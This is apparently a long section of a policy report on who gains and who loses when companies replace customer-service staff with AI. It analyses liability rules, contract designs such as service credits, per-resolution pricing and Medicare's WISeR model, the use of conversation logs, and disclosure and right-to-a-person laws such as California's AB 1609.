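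Arbitration clauses sometimes backfire on companies, which usually pay most of the arbitrator's fees. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate more than 5,000 couriers' claims, with fees of about $9.5 million. If lawyers could organise customers in the same way, a company would pay far more than $300 to resolve a claim over a $300 mistake.

Arbitration clauses don't bind regulators, who can also demand records and act for customers who never noticed the mistake. But agencies have limited staff and choose few cases. In 2021, the Supreme Court's ruling in AMG Capital Management took away the FTC's usual way of recovering customers' money through the courts. The FTC can still get money through a settlement, as it did with DoNotPay, or through slower procedures.

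Insurance can weaken whatever incentive remains. If an insurer paid 80% of the airline's class settlement in return for a flat premium, the class action would add only 0.012 to α. Bauer notes that an insurer can restore the incentive by checking how well the firm catches AI mistakes and charging careless firms more. In January 2026, some insurers began excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A firm without cover bears more of each claim, but it may be unable to pay a large one.

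### The EU's withdrawn liability rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims like these easier to win. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

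The directive would have done little for customers with small losses. Even if the presumption had raised the customer's chance of winning the C$650 claim from 70% to 90%, pursuing it would still have left the customer about C$30 worse off on average. The disclosure rule would not have covered ordinary customer-service chatbots, which don't count as high-risk systems. The customer would still have had to show that the company was at fault, which is difficult if it described a mediocre service accurately. The directive's withdrawal matters more to people with serious injuries, for whom a lawsuit is worth the cost and the evidence is hard to get.

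The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Customers can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. A patient harmed by defective diagnostic software could claim under the directive, but a passenger who overpaid for a flight on a chatbot's advice would have to rely on national contract and consumer law.

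## Contracts that share savings or tie pay to quality

A government department, or a company that outsources its helpdesk, can agree with its supplier beforehand who keeps the money AI saves and who pays if the service gets worse, whereas a passenger who overpays for a flight can only react after paying. Households can't negotiate such terms, but a regulator can sometimes impose similar ones for them.

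| Contract | Who keeps the saving | Who bears a loss of quality | What someone must measure | How the provider can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly billing | Client | Client | Hours worked | Work slowly or raise the rate |
| Fixed price | Provider, until renewal | Client | Nothing | Do less work |
| Fixed price with service credits | Provider, minus credits | Both, depending on the credit | Failures | Record fewer failures |
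| Payment per resolved case | Deployer and its AI supplier | Customer | Resolved cases | Count customers who gave up |
| Share of savings | Payer and provider | Whoever goes without | What the payer would have spent | Refuse too much |
| Warranty | Provider, minus claims | Provider, if customers can prove it | Proven mistakes | Make claiming difficult |

### Hourly bills and fixed prices

Suppose a law firm charges $500 an hour and takes ten hours to review a contract. If AI cuts the work to four hours, the bill falls from $5,000 to $2,000 and the client saves $3,000. The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, applied this principle of hourly billing to AI in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). A lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool to draft a court document may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the draft, but not for the hours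 that drafting used to take. The association's opinions are advisory, but the state bodies that discipline lawyers often follow them.

When a law firm bills by the hour, the client gets both the saving from AI and any loss of quality, so it can sensibly decide how much AI it wants the firm to use. A company whose helpdesk serves its own employees is in a similar position. Hourly billing also gives the firm a reason to check the AI's work. If a lawyer spends two extra hours looking up every case the AI cited, the firm earns another $1,000, whereas under a fixed fee it would earn nothing extra for those hours.

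The drawback is that the firm has little reason to use AI. Unless it can sell the six spare hours to somebody else, it loses $3,000 on this job, and it would have to charge $1,250 an hour to make up the loss. AI suppliers have a similar incentive to do more work than necessary. Zhang and colleagues point out that a supplier that charges by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, earns more from longer answers.

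A flat fee can split the gain from AI between the firm and the client. If the firm charges $3,500 for the review, the client saves $1,500 and the firm earns $875 for each of its four hours. But Opinion 512 warns that if AI makes the work much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, accepted the opinion's limits on hourly bills but found its limits on flat fees potentially troubling. The objection has some force, because a firm that had to pass the whole saving on to clients under either billing method would gain nothing from investing in the tools. But the warning is about unchanged fees, so the reduced fee of $3,500 would probably be acceptable.

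A provider paid a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, including what it saves by checking less. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte's report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist, and Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value. Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

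The client, the department DEWR, did not find the errors. The letters it later released include an enquiry from a journalist whom a welfare academic had contacted. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes further corrections in February 2026, after Deloitte's first corrected version.

The department says the substance of the review still holds, so the errors may have done it little harm. But refunds like this are a weak deterrent. These errors were found because the report was public and a specialist happened to read it closely. If only one such report in five came to light, the average refund per faulty report would be about A$19,000, and a consultancy that saved A$40,000 by skipping its checks would still profit. The bad publicity probably worried Deloitte more than the refund did.

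A client can demand a share of the saving when a fixed price comes up for renewal, as the accounting firm KPMG did with its own auditor. KPMG International told Grant Thornton UK to pass on what it saved by using AI, and threatened to hire another auditor if it refused, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell from $416,000 to $357,000, a cut of 14%. KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so AI doesn't explain the whole cut.

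Few clients know as much about the cost of an audit as KPMG, which is itself an audit firm. Average audit fees rose in every European country but one in the year before a survey published in November 2025. Like any price agreed beforehand, KPMG's lower fee only moved money between KPMG and its auditor, and did not make the audit any better.

### Service credits

A service credit can change the provider's decision because it depends on how well the service works. The helpdesk with a million contacts a year saves $5 million with AI and causes 100,000 extra failures. Each failure costs the customer $80, of which $16 already returns to the deployer, so the deployer still gains $3.4 million, or $34 per failure. If it owes a credit of more than $34 for every failed contact, it loses money by automating everything. A credit of $64 covers the rest of the customer's loss, which makes the returned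 share α equal to 1.

A much smaller credit is enough if the deployer can sort its contacts into hard and simple ones. Automating the hard contacts saves it $2.2 million and causes 90,000 failures, or about $24 saved per failure, but it already loses $16 of that to lost business and claims. A credit above about $8.50 per failure therefore keeps people on the hard contacts. Automating the simple contacts saves $280 per failure, so only a credit above $264 would prevent it.

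| Credit per failure | Deployer's result if it automates everything | Customers' result | Deployer's choice if it can't sort | Deployer's choice if it can sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$3.4m | −$6.4m | Automate everything | Automate everything |
| $10 | +$2.4m | −$5.4m | Automate everything | Automate simple contacts |
| $40 | −$0.6m | −$2.4m | Keep staff | Automate simple contacts |
| $64 | −$3.0m | $0 | Keep staff | Automate simple contacts |
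| $300 | −$26.6m | +$23.6m | Keep staff | Keep staff |

Nobody knows the harm to the dollar, but the credit doesn't have to match it exactly. A deployer that can sort will make the best choice with any credit between $8.50 and $264.

Credits should also apply when human staff fail. Suppose the staff fail on 50,000 contacts a year, and a new AI system would fail on only 40,000 and save the deployer $2 million. If the deployer owed $64 for each AI failure and nothing for staff failures, switching would add $2.56 million in credits. That is more than the savings, so it would keep the staff even though the AI is cheaper and better. If it owed the same credit on every failure, it would owe $3.2 million with the staff and $2.56 million with the AI, so it would switch. Crediting only AI failures also gives the deployer a reason to pass a chat that is going badly to a person just before it ends,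 so that the failure counts as human.

A credit on every failure costs the deployer $3.2 million a year even if it keeps its staff, and the deployer will add roughly that much to its price. Customers then pay more up front and receive a credit when something goes wrong, a little like insurance.

Providers usually protect themselves by capping credits at a share of the fee. If the helpdesk's customers pay it $10 million a year and the cap is 10%, it owes at most $1 million a year. With a $64 credit, automating the simple contacts costs it $640,000 in credits, and automating the hard ones too raises the total only to the $1 million cap. The helpdesk gains about $400,000 by adding the hard contacts, so the cap undoes the credit's deterrent effect where the harm is greatest.

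Many contracts also pay the credit only to customers who ask for it, and most won't. In Britain, by contrast, the larger broadband providers have automatically paid customers for slow repairs and missed engineer visits since 2019, under a scheme set up by the regulator, Ofcom. But the scheme pays nothing for wrong advice, which is harder to establish than a missed visit.

### Paying per resolved case

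Many deployers buy their AI from a supplier and pay for each case it resolves, which looks like payment for quality. Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per conversation with a successful outcome. Successful outcomes include completed procedures, conversations in which the customer confirms that the answer helped, for instance by typing "Ok thanks", and conversations in which the customer stays silent for 24 hours after the last reply.

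A customer who stops replying may have given up. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 50 get a good answer, 20 ask for a person and 30 close the window in frustration. At $0.99 a case, the supplier can charge for 80 cases, or $79.20, of which $29.70 is for people it didn't help. The deployer has only a weak reason to object, because it pays $0.99 for each customer who gave up and avoids a $6 conversation with staff. It loses only if the customer later complains or leaves.

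Suppliers have tightened their definitions of a resolved case. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period, but may still count the case as resolved if the customer phones instead. On voice calls, Intercom charges nothing if the caller asks for a person. That protects the deployer from paying for failures, but a supplier then earns more if callers find it hard to ask. Intercom also charges for some planned handovers to staff, which it counts as successful outcomes, and this gives it an incentive to make those handovers.

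Zendesk, another helpdesk software company, waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. It counts the case as a verified resolution if the model judges that the customer got what they asked for, and otherwise as contained, meaning only that the customer didn't come back. The check should catch many of the 30 frustrated customers. It will miss a household that politely accepted a wrong answer about a cancellation fee, because that conversation looks successful.

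In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled contracts that reward only part of a job. A worker divides time between a task the employer can measure and one it can't, and an hour is equally tiring on either task. If the measured task carries any bonus, however small, the worker spends all their time on it. If the other task is essential, the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus. The worker then has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. This result assumes that the worker is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

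Suppose an AI supplier is paid $0.99 for each case it closes without staff. An hour of engineering spent on closing more cases adds 100 of them and earns the supplier $99. An hour spent on accuracy prevents 20 wrong answers, which saves customers $1,600 but earns the supplier nothing. Unless it fears losing the contract, the supplier will spend every hour on closing more cases. Changing the price per case doesn't help, because accuracy still earns nothing.

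Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing jobs by how easily the employer can measure them, so that one worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a steady wage. A deployer could pay its AI supplier per case for forgotten passwords and local outages, where success is obvious, and give disputes about fees to salaried staff. This is close to the division between simple and hard contacts that harms customers least, and the deployer doesn't have to measure quality on the hard ones.

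### Medicare pays for refused treatments

Medicare has been testing a contract that pays technology companies a share of the money they save it. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to either ask for approval before providing any of 13 services or have the bill reviewed before Medicare pays it. Medicare's managers consider these services, which include electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, prone to waste. One company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. The programme, called WISeR, will run until the end of 2031 unless Congress stops it.

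The method of payment appears in CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, from the agency that runs Medicare:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area. The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare's ordinary contractors rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company can't take credit for those rejections. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score.

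For a treatment with a $4,000 benchmark and a 10% discount, the company earns $900 per refusal with a good quality score, $810 with the worst score, and nothing for an approval. Suppose it rightly refuses 10,000 requests and earns $9 million. If it then wrongly refuses another 2,000, of which 400 succeed on resubmission or appeal, and its score falls to the worst level, it earns $810 on each of the remaining 11,600 refusals, or about $9.4 million. In general, about 11% more refusals that stand make up for the worst possible score.

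CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards besides the multiplier. A clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense, and the company gets at most one payment per patient and treatment. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or end the contract, which would cost the company far more than losing 10%. Companies must also exempt from review any doctor who makes at least ten requests in an assessment period and has at least 90% approved. This saves the company work, since those doctors' requests rarely earn it anything.

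The arrangement is weakest when a patient or doctor gives up. CMS takes back the company's payment after a successful appeal, but only a rejected claim can be appealed, so someone must first provide the treatment and risk never getting paid. If the patient goes without treatment, the refusal stands and the company keeps its $900. The patient is like the customer who closes the chat window, but may suffer months of pain as a result. The patient may also lose nothing, or even benefit, if the treatment was as useless as CMS suspects.

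The early results don't show how many refusals were wrong. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which covers Washington state, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, which covers Ohio, told doctors in its presentation *CMS WISeR Model* that it had approved about 80% of requests since May. All the companies work under the same formula, so the formula can't explain the differences between them, though it may push all of them towards refusing.

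The rushed launch did clearer damage. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of refusal. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three days. Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request automatically until it was.

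*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Sen. Cantwell, includes a survey of 16 hospitals that found longer waits in Washington. Approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so they aren't neutral, but the CMS letters support their account of the delays. In June, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) complained in a letter that CMS had still not released comprehensive data.

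A contract that shares savings also needs an estimate of what the payer would otherwise have spent. WISeR's formula assumes that each refusal saves the average cost of the treatment, and doesn't subtract the cost of whatever the patient gets instead. Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to refusals. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that most of the spending at issue is on skin substitutes. Separate changes to what Medicare pays for them should cut that spending by nearly 90% in 2026, far more than refusals are likely to save. CMS adjusts the benchmark to current prices; otherwise the companies would earn a quarter of savings they didn't produce.

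CMS could keep the 25% share and still remove most of the temptation by fining companies for each wrong refusal its audits find. If it audits one refusal in ten and takes back the $900 for each mistake it finds, the fine would need to be more than $8,100 per mistake found. CMS could instead pay a flat fee for each review, whatever the decision. Medicare's ordinary contractors already work roughly this way, since CMS covers the cost of their reviews and they earn nothing extra by refusing.

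WISeR may not last long enough for either change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December.

### Warranties and insurance

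With a warranty, the provider promises to pay for certain mistakes whether or not it was careless. The airline whose chatbot gives 25,000 wrong answers a year could promise to honour whatever the chatbot tells a customer. Customers would then need only the transcript to claim, so far more of them would. If 30% did, at $300 each, the airline would pay $2.25 million a year instead of $37,500. That isn't enough to make it rehire its staff, but it would have a much stronger reason to fix the chatbot, because preventing a wrong answer would save it an average of $90 instead of $1.50.

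A provider's promise of compensation is worth only what it can pay. Insurance should help, and since 2025 insurers have sold cover specifically for AI errors, some of it worth tens of millions of dollars per organisation. Bauer shows that this cover does little to help clients identify careful firms unless the insurer inspects the firms it insures.

Suppose a firm with $1 million of its own money and $10 million of insurance promises to pay clients up to $11 million. If the insurer charges every firm the same premium, the insured $10 million costs a careless firm no more than a careful one. The promise costs the careless firm more only because it is more likely to lose its own $1 million. The insurance may let the careful firm reassure clients with bigger jobs, but it doesn't widen the range of jobs on which clients can use the promise to tell the two firms apart.

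In Bauer's model, the amount that separates good firms from bad ones is W + (1 + λ)qK. W is the firm's own money, K is the insurance, λ is what the insurer adds to the premium for its costs, and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how good the firm is. With λ at 20% and an audit that works half the time, the figure rises from $1 million to $7 million. The audit would have to cover staff rosters, training records and drills in which people practise catching the AI's mistakes. Clients sometimes see the resulting insurance terms in tenders. Those who do can learn about the firm from them and need the promise less.

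### Whether complete logs make quality easier to contract on

These contracts work better if someone can prove what happened, which the government in the prison model could not do. Helpdesks have recorded phone calls for decades, but checking a call took nearly as long as the call itself. An AI system stores every conversation as text, which another AI can read at little cost. The buyer can also compare the old and new versions by asking both the same test questions.

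With the logs and the billing records, a reviewer can measure some qualities that nobody could previously write into a contract, such as whether the helpdesk notices a pensioner on the wrong tariff. The reviewer can count the customers who contacted the helpdesk and ended up on a more expensive tariff than they needed, and the company could owe a credit for each of them.

Reviewing every conversation is also unnecessary. Suppose experts check 10,000 of the helpdesk's million contacts, chosen at random, at $5 each. If they find that 15% failed, the true failure rate is very likely within 0.7 percentage points of that, or 7,000 of the million contacts. At $64 per failure, the deployer owes about $9.6 million, give or take $450,000, and the check costs $50,000. The sample doesn't identify most of the customers who lost out, so the deployer would have to pay by lowering everyone's bills, which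 gives it the same incentive to prevent failures as compensating those customers directly.

Judging a supplier on a large sample makes good quality cheaper to buy. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a client that pays for AI-written text according to an automatic quality score and can't see which model wrote it. Suppose a good model costs the supplier 3 cents an answer and is right 80% of the time, while a cheap one costs 1 cent and is right 70% of the time. If the client pays for each correct answer, it must pay at least 20 cents to make the good model worthwhile for the supplier, or an average of $16 per hundred answers.

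Suppose the client pays $3.50 for every hundred answers, but only if at least 76 are right. The good model passes about 87% of the time and the cheap one about 11%, so the supplier uses the good model, and the client pays about $3.05 on average. Saig and colleagues showed that when the client doesn't know the supplier's costs, the best contracts of this kind correspond to statistical tests. The client in effect pays only when the evidence against the cheap model is strong enough. In their experiments, not knowing the costs made these contracts only slightly worse.

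The score has to reflect real quality, but a supplier whose pay depends on an AI reviewer will tune its answers to score well with that reviewer. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again, and the unmeasured task is now whatever the reviewer misses. Keeping the test questions secret, changing them often, and having people recheck some of the reviewer's verdicts would help.

Logs are also incomplete. T-Tech's researchers couldn't always confirm past staff replies from the records available to its AI, so a reviewer with the same records would sometimes be unable to tell whether an answer was right. Logs also don't show what customers did after reading a bad answer, or which households never made contact because they had heard the helpdesk was useless.

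Proof of quality also does little unless money depends on it. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, letting customers verify the service they received helped far less than making sellers liable for inadequate service. WISeR has records of every request and an official quality score, but a company with the worst score loses only a tenth of its pay.

The provider usually holds the logs, and if it also chooses which conversations the experts review, the sample is unreliable. A company that outsources its helpdesk can insist on drawing the sample itself and keeping its own copy of every conversation. A household has no such right in its broadband contract, and may lose its transcript when it closes the chat window.

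## Disclosure rules and the right to reach a person

Lawmakers can require companies to tell customers more about the service or to let them reach a person, which households can't negotiate for themselves. Several governments have recently done one or both. The most detailed American attempt is a California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Three things a company could disclose

A company that replaces staff with AI could tell customers that it uses AI, how well the AI performs, or how much money it saves. These disclosures affect different conditions that let the company keep the savings, though people tend to group them together as transparency.

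| What the broadband company could tell households | Condition it could weaken | What else households would need |
|---|---|---|
| You are talking to an AI | None directly | A person to ask for, or another provider |
| 5,000 households lost money on a wrong answer last year | Quality is hard to see | The same figure from rivals, and a way to leave |
| AI saves us $1.5 million a year | The price doesn't fall with costs | Bargaining power, or a regulator that sets the price |

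Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard to provide and the most common in law. It can also protect the deployer. UnitedHealth, for instance, would probably have faced a weaker lawsuit if it had disclosed its algorithm.

Disclosing the saving helps customers who can bargain, as KPMG did over its audit fee. A household that learned about the $1.5 million would have nobody to take it up with. The recent customer-service laws don't require this disclosure.

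### When customers learn they are talking to a bot

In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company, who received sales calls offering to renew a loan. When the company didn't reveal that the caller was a bot, the bot sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curt with it and thought it was less knowledgeable and caring.

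A company facing a drop like that has a strong reason not to disclose and probably won't unless the law requires it. It is harder to say whether customers gained from the disclosure. Some turned down a loan they would have been better off without, and others may have missed a useful one. The experiment also took place when talking bots were still a novelty.

Part of the effect comes from just labeling a reply as AI. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that people felt more heard after reading replies written by AI than by people, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. If Alibaba's customers guessed they were talking to AI, this could explain some of the low ratings they gave to chats the AI finished alone.

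Disclosure can also help a company keep customers when its AI fails. In experiments that Nika Mozafari, Welf Weiger and Maik Hammerschmidt published in 2022, telling customers they were talking to a bot lowered their trust when the matter was important. But when the bot couldn't solve the problem, customers who knew it was a bot were more willing to stay with the company, presumably because they expected less of it. If real customers behave the same way, disclosure reduces the business a deployer loses through bad answers, and so lowers its returned share α.

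### Published ratings of hospitals and nursing homes

No study has measured what happens when companies must publish the error rates of their AI helpdesks. The closest evidence comes from American health care, where governments have published quality figures for more than thirty years.

New York began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery around 1990. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum found in 2004 that hospitals flagged for high death rates lost about 10% of their bypass patients over the next year and later improved their results. Jonathan Kolstad found in 2013 that surgeons in Pennsylvania also improved after seeing how they compared with their colleagues, and that professional pride mattered about four times as much as the prospect of more patients. If people who run helpdesks react similarly, publishing error rates might help even where customers can't leave.

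Surgeons could also improve their figures by choosing their patients. In 2003 David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. After the reports came out, surgeons operated on healthier patients, costs rose and the sickest patients did worse. Both states had adjusted the death rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed.

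Early quality figures for nursing homes barely changed where patients went, since most people can't compare a dozen clinical measures. In 2008 Medicare introduced a single rating of one to five stars, which is easier to understand. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky found that one-star homes then typically lost about 8% of their market share, while five-star homes gained about 6%.

A response of that size would matter to a deployer. Suppose the company with a million helpdesk contacts a year has 400,000 customers, each worth $100 a year in profit, and a one-star rating drives away 8% of them. It would lose another $3.2 million a year in profit, raising α from 0.2 to 0.6. That is just below the 0.625 needed to stop it from automating everything, but well above the 0.31 needed to keep people on the hard contacts. Broadband customers whose street has only one cable network would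 respond much less.

Nursing homes could inflate their star ratings because they supplied much of the data themselves. In 2018 Xu Han, Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal estimated that about 6% of the California homes they studied had probably inflated their scores. Homes also used to report staffing for the two weeks before their inspection. After Medicare switched to payroll records, Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found that staffing was lower than homes had reported and fell sharply at weekends.

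An AI helpdesk could do the same without lying. Suppose it answers 2% of simple questions and 20% of hard ones wrongly, and a fifth of the questions it receives are hard. Its error rate is 5.6%. If it moves half of the hard questions to a web form that doesn't count towards the published error rate, that rate falls to 4% although no answer has improved. To prevent this, an outsider would have to draw the sample from every contact, including forms and abandoned chats.

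British broadband customers already have some comparable figures. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes the number of complaints it receives about each large provider per 100,000 customers, as well as average waiting times on the phone. These figures help a household avoid a provider that is slow to answer the phone, but they don't show how many customers believed a wrong answer.

### California's AB 1609

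In January 2026 California Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat, introduced the Right to Human Customer Service Act. As introduced, the bill would have required large businesses to connect customers with a live representative within five minutes of a request, by chat or phone, according to his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026). Lawmakers weakened it several times before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) contains the early versions, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) contains the final text.

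| | Early 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | One hour, and no more than 15 minutes at a stretch |
| What the business must do | Meet the limit | Make a good-faith effort to meet it |
| Complaints process | Required | Not required |
| Power to write detailed rules | Attorney General | Nobody |
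| Penalty | Up to $10,000 for a pattern of violations | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation |

The final law covers businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue nationwide. The fictional broadband company takes in $48 million, so the law wouldn't cover it. The law also exempts credit bureaus, free services, most communications by hospitals, and phone and water companies that comply with the state's own service rules.

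A covered business can't present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person at any point through an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request, without first letting the AI try to help.

The right to reach a person also applies to a company that uses no AI but leaves callers on hold for an hour. Like a service credit that covers every failure, it does not penalise a company merely for automating.

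A business that had no phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to open one, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way. In the June version of the bill, the date was 1 January 2026. The later date gave companies about three months after the signing to close their phone lines and serve customers only by chat. The time limits don't apply to email, web forms or voicemail, so a company can steer people towards those.

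Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and customers can't sue under it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), enforcement would cost at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year if the Attorney General hired staff for it, and nothing if the Attorney General chose not to act.

The penalty could be huge or trivial because the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If 1,000 Californians each wait too long, the company could owe almost $10 million if every case counts separately, but at most $5,000 if they all count as one violation. In *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked lawmakers to rule out counting violations by customer or call. Lawmakers didn't do that, but they did include a generous defence, under which a business has made a good-faith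 effort if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance.

Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by understaffing its California helpdesk, and there is a 5% chance that a prosecutor will bring a case. If the court would count 200 violations, the penalty would be about $2 million. The expected penalty is then about $100,000, so the company would expect to profit from understaffing even though it might have to pay.

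### The case for the law and the objections to it

The Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include call-centre staff, sponsored the bill. The union argued that chatbots trap customers in loops of scripted replies, and that losing a few hours or missing a prescription can be serious. It also wanted to protect its members' jobs.

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) comes close to this report's distinction between S and L in describing chatbots as saving the company money while wasting customers' time and frustrating them. The analysis opens with the claim about chatbots that "everybody hates them", and its evidence consists of surveys. Most of the evidence in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) also comes from surveys, including an Ipsos survey in which 88% of people preferred talking to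 a human and only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively.

Those answers describe bots from several years ago, and newer ones such as T-Tech's make far fewer mistakes. Lawmakers had good reason to think that customers dislike chatbots, but little evidence of how much harm current chatbots do.

In one survey in the Senate analysis, 81% of 594 consumers said they would wait at least a minute for a person rather than use an AI assistant immediately. But only about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes, and 13% would wait 11 minutes or more. A 15-minute limit on the wait may therefore push most customers back to the AI, which suits a company that wants to keep its staff small.

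The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, objected to the five-minute version in March in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It argued that rigid limits ignore swings in demand, which are one of the main reasons for using chatbots, so companies would have to hire more people. It also argued that, because the bill didn't require companies to log or report response times, the Attorney General would have to prove repeated violations from complaints alone.

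An example shows how much the first objection matters. A helpdesk has 12 agents and normally gets 60 calls an hour that need a person. Each call takes ten minutes, so the agents can handle 72 an hour. For one hour a day, the number of calls doubles to 120. At the end of that hour 48 callers are still waiting, and the last of them waits 40 minutes. To cut the longest wait to 15 minutes, the company needs 16 agents during the peak. It needs 19 for a five-minute limit and 20 for a three-minute limit.

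If the company can offer appointments, 12 agents are enough, because they can call the other 48 people back over the next four hours. Allowing appointments therefore answers most of the staffing objection. CalChamber had warned in June that without them, companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times. It asked for companies to have 48 hours to call back, and they got one business day.

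CalChamber also argued that time limits would make agents rush and give worse service. This is a reasonable worry, and an example of Holmström and Milgrom's problem of measured tasks crowding out unmeasured ones. Min Chen and David Grabowski found in 2015 that when California and Ohio set minimum hours of care in nursing homes, the hours rose, but homes used a smaller proportion of highly trained nurses and cut other staff. Even so, serious breaches of care standards became less common.

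A time limit doesn't have to lower quality, though. England set its hospitals a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that it shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. Hospitals also admitted more patients, which raised costs. Helpdesk customers have far less to lose from waiting than emergency patients do, but the study weakens the claim that deadlines speed up service only by making it worse.

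The final law strengthened Reason's other objection, because lawmakers dropped the complaints process and still didn't require companies to log waiting times. A prosecutor who opens an investigation can demand phone records that could prove a violation, but it is hard to know which company to investigate. Phone and chat systems already record waiting times, so requiring companies to report them would have cost very little.

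Reason would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or by AI. This standard is closer to what matters and wouldn't force a company to employ people where AI does better. But the company would report whose problems were solved, and customers who gave up can be counted as successes, as with payment per resolved case. Whether a customer waited 15 minutes is a poor measure of service quality, but it is harder to dispute.

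### Food delivery, Spain, the EU and Congress

Other governments have combined disclosure and access in different ways.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What customers learn | Access to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | Starts 1 January 2027 | That a chatbot is AI, if they might be misled | 15 minutes or an appointment |
| California AB 578, food delivery | In force since January 2026 | Nothing about AI | "Promptly", once automation has failed |
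| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Companies must comply by 28 December 2026 | Audited figures on the service | At any point, with a three-minute standard |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 | That they are dealing with AI | None |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Only a proposal | Whether they have reached AI, and where the agent is | Immediate transfer to someone in the US |

Unlike AB 1609, the California Legislature's *AB-578 Food delivery platforms* (2025) lets a food delivery company use AI first, but the company must connect the customer with a person if the AI can't deal with the problem. The bill also requires a full refund, including the tip, if an order never arrives or is the wrong one, unless the company finds that the customer was responsible or sees evidence of fraud. The driver keeps the tip.

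A right to a refund probably protects customers more than a right to reach a person. If a $30 dinner doesn't arrive, the customer knows it, and a company that must refund the money can't gain by having an AI refuse. α is close to 1 for that loss. The same rule wouldn't work for wrong advice.

Uber supported AB 578 and the trade group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 578 (Bauer-Kahan)*. A company that already gives decent refunds loses little from a rule that makes its rivals do the same. Vasili Triant, who runs a contact-centre software company, told Restaurant Dive that an unhappy customer could now also mean "a potential regulatory consequence when AI doesn't work".

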